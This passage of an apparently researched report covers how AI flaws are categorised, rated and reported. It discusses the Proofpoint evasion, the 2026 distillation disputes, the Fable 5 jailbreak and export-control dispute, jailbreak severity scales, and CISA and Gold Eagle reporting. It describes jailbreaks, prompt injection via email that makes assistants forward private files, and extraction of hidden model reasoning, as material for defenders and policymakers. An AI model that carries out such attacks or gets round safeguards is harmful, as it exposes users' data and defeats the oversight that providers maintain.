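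Databases categorize the Proofpoint case differently, even though it has a CVE identifier. MITRE's record lists the weakness type as "n/a", and INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists it as "Unavailable / Other". NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) uses CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", which doesn't describe a leaked score. NIST's analyst may have chosen CWE-697 because one of its more specific forms is CWE-1039, the entry for altered inputs. The AI Vulnerability Database also treats the case as an adversarial example in AVID (2023), under the title "ProofPoint Evasion".

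The labels differ because copying the model was a means of evading the filter. A better weakness type would be CWE-201, which covers putting sensitive information into data that a product sends out. It is unrelated to AI, but it would direct an engineer to the headers.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from Claude, its AI model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

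That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says that a typical prompt looked harmless on its own, and that the evidence was thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, and it has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the accused companies and used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It also acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation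 in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. In a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The article adds that critics have accused the American companies of training on other people's data without permission. Anthropic later reported further attacks by seven laboratories based in China and said such operations can involve stolen payment cards and login details, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

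The US government took the companies' side in September. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused the three companies Anthropic had named, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation legitimate in general but object to the scale and targets of these campaigns and to the use of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and terms of use.

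Parts of the advisory are unreliable. It lists American models that it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates can't be right as written. Their list for Moonshot AI also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt, so using it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. These problems don't refute the claims about fraudulent accounts, but they are a reason to make the evidence public.

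China's government replied the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in the state newspaper Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*) that the Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

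The countercharge has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with other companies' models, including one of Moonshot's. But anyone can download Moonshot's model, so using it doesn't require false accounts, which are the strongest part of the American complaint. The ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address the use of false accounts.

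The agencies issued their accusation as a cybersecurity advisory, but its three main recommendations don't include a patch. It advises American companies to detect suspicious use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If a provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer will unknowingly receive worse answers, and the provider will have damaged the integrity of its own product.

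### Can ordinary use be an exploit?

ATLAS includes attacks that begin with "legitimate access" to a model, the phrase used in its entry in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Model Inference API Access*. This is reasonable for a catalogue of techniques, because an adversary can misuse a service that works properly, but a vulnerability also requires a flaw in the product.

Distillation on its own doesn't reveal a vulnerability. Each answer goes to the account that asked for it, nobody alters the model, and other customers can still use it. The provider's terms forbid customers to train competing models, but this is a commercial restriction, though a provider could argue that it is a security policy. The terms allow one customer to ask a question and forbid another to ask the same question, depending on what each will do with the answer later, so no software fix could enforce them reliably.

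Password guessing is the best objection, because it shows that volume alone can turn harmless requests into an exploit. A login page that accepts a million guesses has a recognised weakness, even though each guess is an ordinary use of the page. But those guesses reveal a password that the page was supposed to protect. The attacks on OpenAI's last layer and Proofpoint's scores similarly used many permitted requests to uncover something the product was not meant to disclose. Distillation, by contrast, mostly collects the answers that the product exists to provide, and any answer that is useful to a customer is also useful for training.

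Hidden reasoning is harder to classify. Some providers conceal the text a model writes before it answers. A prompt that makes the model reveal this text bypasses a specific protection, which the provider could treat as a vulnerability. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in this way. It says DeepSeek's prompts instead asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Claude was then producing new text on request, as it would for a student who asked for a worked solution.

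The same distinction applies to fake accounts. A bug that lets one account exceed its query limit is a vulnerability in the software that enforces the limit, whatever the attacker does with the extra answers. If an attacker opens thousands of accounts under false names, the only weakness may be in the provider's identity checks. Anthropic has since strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups.

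Developers can distill a model without an account with its provider. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. The provider would see nothing unusual, because those users asked questions for their own reasons and the logs were sold elsewhere. Its engineers would have no flaw to fix and no account to close, so a remedy would have to come from contracts or laws on the sale of data.

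## Rating how severe an AI flaw is

Suppose an instruction hidden in an email makes an AI assistant forward private files on 5% of attempts. CVSS has no field for that percentage, and the danger depends on how often the attacker can try. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 emails works is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If a single email has a 5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 has an over 99% chance that at least one will succeed. An assessor could reasonably call the attack's complexity "low" if the attacker can keep sending emails, or "high" if the company blocks the attacker after one, but the published score would not show which case the assessor had in mind.

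CVSS also measures harm to the wrong system when someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get help hacking a hospital. The chatbot has leaked nothing, its data is intact and it still works, so an assessor would rate all three kinds of harm as "none" and the score would be 0. Version 4.0 also covers harm to other systems, but here the damage comes from a second attack that exploits the hospital's own flaws, which are scored separately.

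Severity also depends on which tools the AI system controls. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft advises judging a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. CVSS can rate these consequences for a finished product, but doing so is much harder for a model that thousands of products use. Customers can adjust a CVSS score for their own circumstances, but no single published score suits both a chatbot that only produces text and an agent that pays invoices.

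### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for those tools. In version 0.5, a draft from 2025, an assessor works out the ordinary CVSS score, then gives a rating of 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten properties of the agent, including how freely it acts, what tools it controls and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The assessor then averages the CVSS score and the total for the ten properties, and adjusts the result for how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw.

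Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 6.5. Before the final adjustment, an agent with a total of 9 and a simple chatbot with a total of 2 would get these scores:

(6.5 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7.75

(6.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4.25

This separates the two products sensibly, but averaging can hide a serious flaw. If the simple chatbot had a flaw as bad as the one in PyTorch, which scored 9.8, its AIVSS score would be only 5.9, even though an attacker could take over the whole machine. Unpredictable behaviour, another of the ten properties, raises the score. That makes sense for an agent that might do anything once hijacked, but unpredictability can also make an attack fail more often.

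AIVSS still starts from CVSS, so it doesn't help much with the jailbroken chatbot and the hospital. In June 2026, the US government and an AI company had to decide how severe a jailbreak of that kind was, with no shared way to rate it.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

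Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without giving any details of the threat. That evening, the government put both models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

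The government was worried about the model behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. According to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*, Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks unlocking Fable 5's dangerous abilities were imminent. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the export controls would not have been necessary if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

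This worry had some basis. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer, agent-like tasks within days. Anthropic had reported this itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions Russian cybercriminals who used jailbreaks in offensive operations.

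Anthropic focused on what Amazon's researchers had obtained, which was a list of software vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws when it tested them. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models. It concluded that the bypass had exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities.

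Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. Its newest products were offline, many of its own foreign employees could not use them, and it was reportedly considering a stock market listing, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Anthropic also ran the comparison tests itself. Amazon's interests are harder to determine. It is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the shutdown, and Kahn (2026) says in Fortune that it is unclear why Amazon decided to test the safeguards.

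Outside reviewers mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", and she regarded what the model had done as ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, arguing that models like Fable 5 were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris was one of them, so her review and the letter aren't fully independent.

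Moussouris's review did not settle the matter with the White House. According to Kahn, an unnamed source said that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made things worse. Even a well-qualified reviewer can fail to resolve a dispute if one side chose her and the other distrusts her.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had argued that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was at least partly right, because Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine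 programming.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It is unclear from that statement whether he still considered the original flaw severe.

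On the published evidence, the jailbreak Amazon found deserved a low severity rating. Anyone with the report could repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, and if those models do the same thing, taking Fable 5 offline protects very few people. But Anthropic was rating only that jailbreak, and its comparison doesn't address the government's fear that a worse one would soon follow. The government was rating the chance that the safeguards as a whole would fail, which a severity score for a single jailbreak can't measure.

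### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to CVSS and argues that AI companies have reached a conclusion that vulnerability managers reached years ago. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, as Anthropic describes it, gives points on four criteria:

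| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new, which ends the rating | Expert-level results, or major help for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4 points) |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | A single vulnerability (0 points) | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
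| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret (0 points) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The total number of points puts the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can't lower this level but can raise it if the points understate the danger, for instance because no quick fix exists or the jailbreak could be combined with another open flaw.

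A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain is rated CJS-0, and the assessor skips the other three criteria. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used logging library. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else would have provided a large capability gain, but one that does the same thing today provides none, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

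The scale handles unreliable attacks better than CVSS does. If an attacker has to sort through many false results to find a useful one, the rating for capability gain goes down, because the attacker is supplying the expertise. If the attack needs many retries, the rating for ease of weaponization goes down. Assessors therefore have a place to record a 5% success rate, though they could still disagree about whether it is too low.

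Other scales treat a jailbreak's reach as the main thing to measure. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, combines the share of vendors affected (25% of the score), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects it works on (30%) and the quality of the answers (30%). In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality. Out of a maximum of 10 points, these four results contribute:

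1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95

That number is useful for comparing techniques because it shows how many companies need to respond. But the number would be just as high if the answers repeated information from a library book, whereas Anthropic would rate such a jailbreak CJS-0.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It is inviting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

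An assessor scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The scores for severity and likelihood add up to a final rating from low to critical.

A capability gain of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic until the site stops working. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak would score 0 unless it produced a better attack than an attacker could buy. A score of 3 means the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would with no safeguards.

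A scope score of 0 means the jailbreak works for one action or target and an attacker can't adapt it. A 3 means it works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Ease of deployment runs from attacks that need an expert's guidance to automated ones that a novice can start with little effort. Ease of discovery runs from techniques that need expensive computing or privileged access to those that anyone can look up.

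These four criteria are nearly the same as Anthropic's, with slightly different names, and both schemes compare the jailbreak with the tools that exist at the time. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. It seems likely that Anthropic did, since it, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum and were already working together on the earlier draft.

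The schemes differ more in how they combine the answers. On Anthropic's scale, capability gain matters most when it is 0. Above 0, it is one of four numbers added together, so a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly could still get many points for being public, broad and easy to use. In the Forum's framework, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a small gain limits how far they can raise the rating. The Forum's rule is better for keeping attention on jailbreaks that give attackers something new, but Anthropic's is safer when assessors are likely to underestimate the gain.

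### Two cases under both schemes

Under both schemes, the rating of Amazon's report depends almost entirely on capability gain. If Anthropic's tests are right, widely available models could do everything in the report, so the gain is 0. On Anthropic's scale, that is enough to rate it CJS-0. Under the Forum's framework, a flaw with a gain of 0 can still be harmful, but the company handles it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

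Suppose, however, that an assessor tries Amazon's technique on harder code and Fable 5 finds a flaw that no other available model can find. The gain is now above 0, and the other three answers start to count:

| Criterion | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth or scope | Above 0, because the technique found more than one vulnerability | Probably above 0, but not 3 unless it also works for an unrelated kind of attack |
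| Ease of weaponization or deployment | Less than full marks, because Amazon's researchers did part of the work by hand | Less than 3 for the same reason |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | Arguably 0 while the report was confidential, and full marks once the press had described the technique | 3 once anyone could look the technique up |

The last row changed within days of Amazon's call to officials, although the technique and the model stayed the same. This publicity doesn't affect the rating if the capability gain is 0, but it could raise the rating considerably if the gain is above 0.

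This possibility also limits what Anthropic's tests can show. Amazon's report covers only the code that its researchers tried. Other models could match those results, but they might not match everything the technique could unlock. Anthropic says that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's account is consistent with that. To be confident of a 0, though, an assessor should also test the technique on harder tasks.

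In a hypothetical severe case, a model without safeguards can carry out an entire attack on a company's network. A researcher finds a jailbreak of the public version in one afternoon and tells only the developer. The jailbreak gets the model to write advanced malware and to find serious flaws that no other available model can find in widely used server software, though it doesn't unlock whole attacks. It works on the first attempt, even for someone with little experience of language models.

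| Criterion | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, because the results match an expert's and could do severe harm | High, but below 3, because the model still does less than it would without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | High, because it works on many flaws and on malware | 3, because finding flaws and writing malware are unrelated kinds of work |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | High, because it works on the first attempt | High, but 3 only if a novice can also automate the attack |
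| Discoverability or ease of discovery | 0 because the reporter kept it secret, or full marks if others could easily find it | Above 0, because it took an afternoon and no special access |

Both schemes would rate this case as serious, but they treat secrecy differently. Anthropic gives the lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the highest to one so easy to find that it might as well be public. This jailbreak fits both descriptions. The Forum rates how hard the technique is to find, so the researcher's discretion matters less. The Forum's approach makes more sense here, because another researcher or a criminal could have the same idea the next day.

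If someone posts the jailbreak online, the disagreement disappears. The case would then be a strong candidate for CJS-4, like one of Anthropic's own examples. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes that example as a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. The Forum's rating would rise too, but it would reach the maximum on every component only if the jailbreak unlocked everything the model could do.

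If another company releases a free model a month later that can find the same flaws and write the same malware, capability gain drops to 0 under both schemes. A jailbreak that was rated critical then hardly counts, even though the original model has not improved.

Neither scheme suits a shop's refund agent, because a customer who jailbreaks it gains no new ability to attack computers. CVSS suits it better. A company that sells AI agents therefore needs both a rating of what an attacker can do to the product and a rating of what the product can help an attacker do to others.

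### Giving the assessment to government

CNAS proposed a different solution on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports. For each report, they would reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity, share the result across the government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

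CNAS proposes four criteria of its own:

- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an agent carrying out an extended task.
- Unlocks are the dangerous abilities or information it releases, compared with what people can already get.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

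Three of these resemble the industry's criteria, but depth is new. Depth could matter a great deal for a model like Mythos 5, whose greatest danger lies in long tasks it carries out on its own, because a jailbreak that stops working after one answer is much less useful for such tasks. CNAS's criteria also cover chemical and biological weapons, while both industry schemes cover only cyberattacks. However, CNAS doesn't assign points, so two officials could agree on all four answers and still disagree about the overall severity.

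The response would depend on the rating. The company might only have to patch a minor jailbreak. For a worse one, it might have to limit access to people who verify their identity, or shut off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In the Fable 5 case, officials went from a phone call to export controls in about a day, with no agreed steps in between.

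If this process had existed in June, then before acting, the government would have tested the claim that weaker models could do the same thing. That alone might have prevented the shutdown. Who chose Moussouris would also have mattered less, because the government would have had its own assessment.

A government assessor isn't necessarily neutral, however. The White House's complaint about Moussouris was political, and officials could put similar pressure on CAISI, which is part of the department that imposed the controls. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers for intelligence, so it has reasons to keep some techniques secret. CNAS would let these bodies authorise disclosure, which could leave a researcher waiting for permission to warn the public. The process would be easier to trust if they had a fixed deadline for that decision and published the criteria behind each rating.

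### Objections to the scales

Companies would usually rate jailbreaks of their own products, and they have an incentive to rate them low. Anthropic's scale raises this concern because the company published it just after a dispute in which it mainly argued that the jailbreak offered no capability gain. Under the scale's own rule, a finding of no capability gain ends the rating at once. The rule against lowering a level afterwards doesn't help much if the assessor can enter a 0 at the start.

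Software companies already score their own flaws under CVSS, and outsiders can challenge those scores. Outsiders can also challenge an AI company's ratings if the company states which other models it tested, on which tasks and with what results. Anthropic named the models it compared with Fable 5, which is a good start. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing. But outsiders can't repeat a comparison if the company keeps the jailbreak secret, so the cases that matter most still need an outside assessor. This is the best argument for CNAS's proposal, and a reason for the Forum to require a second rating from someone other than the developer for any flaw near the top of its scale.

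The moving baseline is a harder problem. As AI models improve, more dangerous abilities become widely available, so jailbreaks that release them get lower severity ratings. Every jailbreak could score lower than it would have a year before, even while attackers as a group become far more dangerous. A careless company could also lower everyone else's ratings by releasing a powerful model with weak safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, while the same search found none for Fable 5. If an assessor counts a jailbroken Grok as an existing tool, Fable 5's jailbreaks look less severe because another company's safeguards are weak.

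The argument for a moving baseline is that it measures what a fix would achieve. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model hardly slows them down but takes a useful tool away from defenders. For this reason, Anthropic allows Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other models can find. This is a good reason to use a moving baseline when deciding what one company should fix first. Deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous requires a fixed measure, because severity ratings based on a moving baseline fall as models improve.

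The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. A practical first step would be to include the date and the comparison models in every rating. Without these details, a 0 will mislead anyone who reads it in 2028, but people can check and update a rating such as "Capability gain 0 in July 2026, compared with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7."

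Assessors also disagree about severity even when they use a mature system. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the system's questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already scored. Differences in interests or information between assessors can't explain why the same person's ratings changed.

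Capability gain is probably harder to judge than anything in CVSS, because it requires an estimate of what attackers could do without the jailbreak. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine security experts estimated how much AI would change the risk in one attack scenario. They gave estimates before and after a discussion, and varied greatly in how confident they were.

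Disagreement also affects ratings more in the new schemes. Disputed answers could change the CVSS scores of PyTorch's second flaw and EchoLeak by less than three points. For a jailbreak, whether the capability gain is scored 0 or 1 determines whether the other three answers count. An assessor who can't decide between those two scores should report the results for both.

Anthropic accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect but says a shared one would still help companies and governments communicate approximate severity. Similarly, most of the CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed knew about its problems but still found it useful. Even an unreliable score can help if assessors publish the answers behind it. With those answers, both sides in the Fable 5 dispute could have seen that they disagreed about capability gain and tested that claim before anyone shut down the model.

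## Sharing reports and keeping the categories current

Suppose a bank discovers that an AI assistant it bought will forward clients' documents if an incoming email contains instructions to do so. The bank's security team can name the technique and estimate its severity, but other customers using the assistant stay exposed until the team reports the flaw. The team could write to the supplier and could also open a case in VINCE, a reporting platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts for CISA. If an attacker has already used the flaw, the bank can also report the incident to CISA.

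The bank's name for the flaw could affect its legal position. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, US law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, "process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. This is broader than the CVE Program's definition. A bank that lets an assistant send files without anyone's approval has a faulty procedure, even if the supplier's product works as described. A jailbreak meets the legal definition only if a model's refusals count as a security control, and companies disagree about whether they do.

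### CISA's playbook for AI incidents and vulnerabilities

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. CISA describes it as a voluntary process for sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities "associated with AI systems". It therefore covers flaws in AI, unlike most of what the US government has set up since.

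The playbook contains a checklist of what to send, which a commentary in CyberScoop describes as one of the playbook's most notable parts. In broad terms, a company describes what happened, which AI system it affected, what technical evidence exists and what the company has done about it. The bank would send the text of the malicious email, the assistant's name and version, and whether removing the permission to forward files had stopped the attack. It can also mark who may see the information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels from "red", for named recipients only, to "clear", for anyone.

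CISA can then combine the report with others, warn organisations that may be affected, coordinate disclosure with the supplier and publish an advisory. Its announcement of the playbook does not mention CVE, CWE, ATLAS or any other standard set of categories, and nobody has to use one because the process is voluntary. This helps a bank in the middle of an incident, which should not have to choose between CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 before asking for help. But two banks could report the same flaw under different names, and CISA would have to work out that they match. A bank can make matching easier by adding the ATLAS technique to its report and leaving the CWE entry to the supplier.

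The legal protections come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. If a company follows the Act's conditions, which include removing irrelevant personal information, nobody can sue it for sharing, and regulators generally can't use what it shared to take action against its lawful activities. The information is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Act covers information about cybersecurity threats and security vulnerabilities, so a report that a model ranks job applicants unfairly would probably get no protection.

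Companies also cannot count on the Act staying in force. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it in November for less than three months, and then extended it again. A company's lawyers should check that it is in force on the day the company sends a report.

### From a sharing centre to Gold Eagle

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already have centres of this kind, where members exchange warnings. The new centre would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The plan also called for agencies to tell companies about known AI vulnerabilities, through existing channels where possible. It set no launch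 date for the centre and no categories for it to use.

The government took a different approach in 2026, when an executive order of 2 June told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it was already receiving and prioritising reports. It exists mainly because AI models now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can sort them. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month of testing (TechTarget, *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*).

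In August, CISA and the Treasury released software that screens reports before they reach VINCE. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that the software validates reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. Anyone can submit a report, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the bank could use the software to report its finding about the assistant. But the White House's announcement does not mention categories for flaws in AI systems.

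Removing duplicate reports depends on classification, and it is harder for AI products. Suppose fifty banks report the same malicious email, which works on assistants from ten suppliers. The software that sorts the reports should merge those about the same assistant but keep a separate case for each supplier, because each supplier has to restrict its own assistant's permissions. If the software compared only the email's text, it would merge all fifty reports into one case, and nine suppliers might never learn that their assistants were affected.

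Critics mostly object that Gold Eagle addresses the wrong problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that security teams had more repairs than they could finish even before AI added more. He points out that federal agencies are missing deadlines on the KEV list, which has more than 1,600 entries. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, makes the same objection in Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026). Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, calls the initiative a "coordination process wearing a technical system's clothes".

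A clearinghouse can't repair anything, and because participation is voluntary, Gold Eagle can't make a supplier act. But if it filtered out duplicates, a volunteer who maintains an open-source library would save time by receiving a report once instead of forty times. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations decide what to patch first.

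Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt wants to know how the models rank severity. Outsiders can't challenge a ranking without seeing the answers behind it, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Joshua Copeland of Crescendo told TechTarget that Gold Eagle also needs minimum standards of evidence and independent validation. For prompt injection, a sensible minimum would include the number of attempts as well as successes.

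Companies also have reasons not to report. By 29 July, the government had not said what confidentiality protections would apply, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Even if the 2015 Act covers these reports, it protects a bank only from lawsuits over the sharing itself. A client could still argue that the bank knew about the flaw and did not fix it.

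A central collection of unrepaired flaws also attracts spies, a danger that Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf raised in July. In November, hackers got into part of the systems of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. The article doesn't connect the break-in to Gold Eagle, but the Treasury helps to run it, and companies deciding whether to send it their secrets will have noticed. President Trump has also fired Sean Cairncross, who presented Gold Eagle to reporters as National Cyber Director. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* argues that success depends on whether industry trusts the system. If so, these events have made success less likely.

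### AI companies as numbering authorities

The CVE Program has responded to the same flood of findings with its pilot, which lets frontier AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their models find. The published terms don't list any participants. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability coordination branch, told a conference in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the program, and Infosecurity Magazine gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

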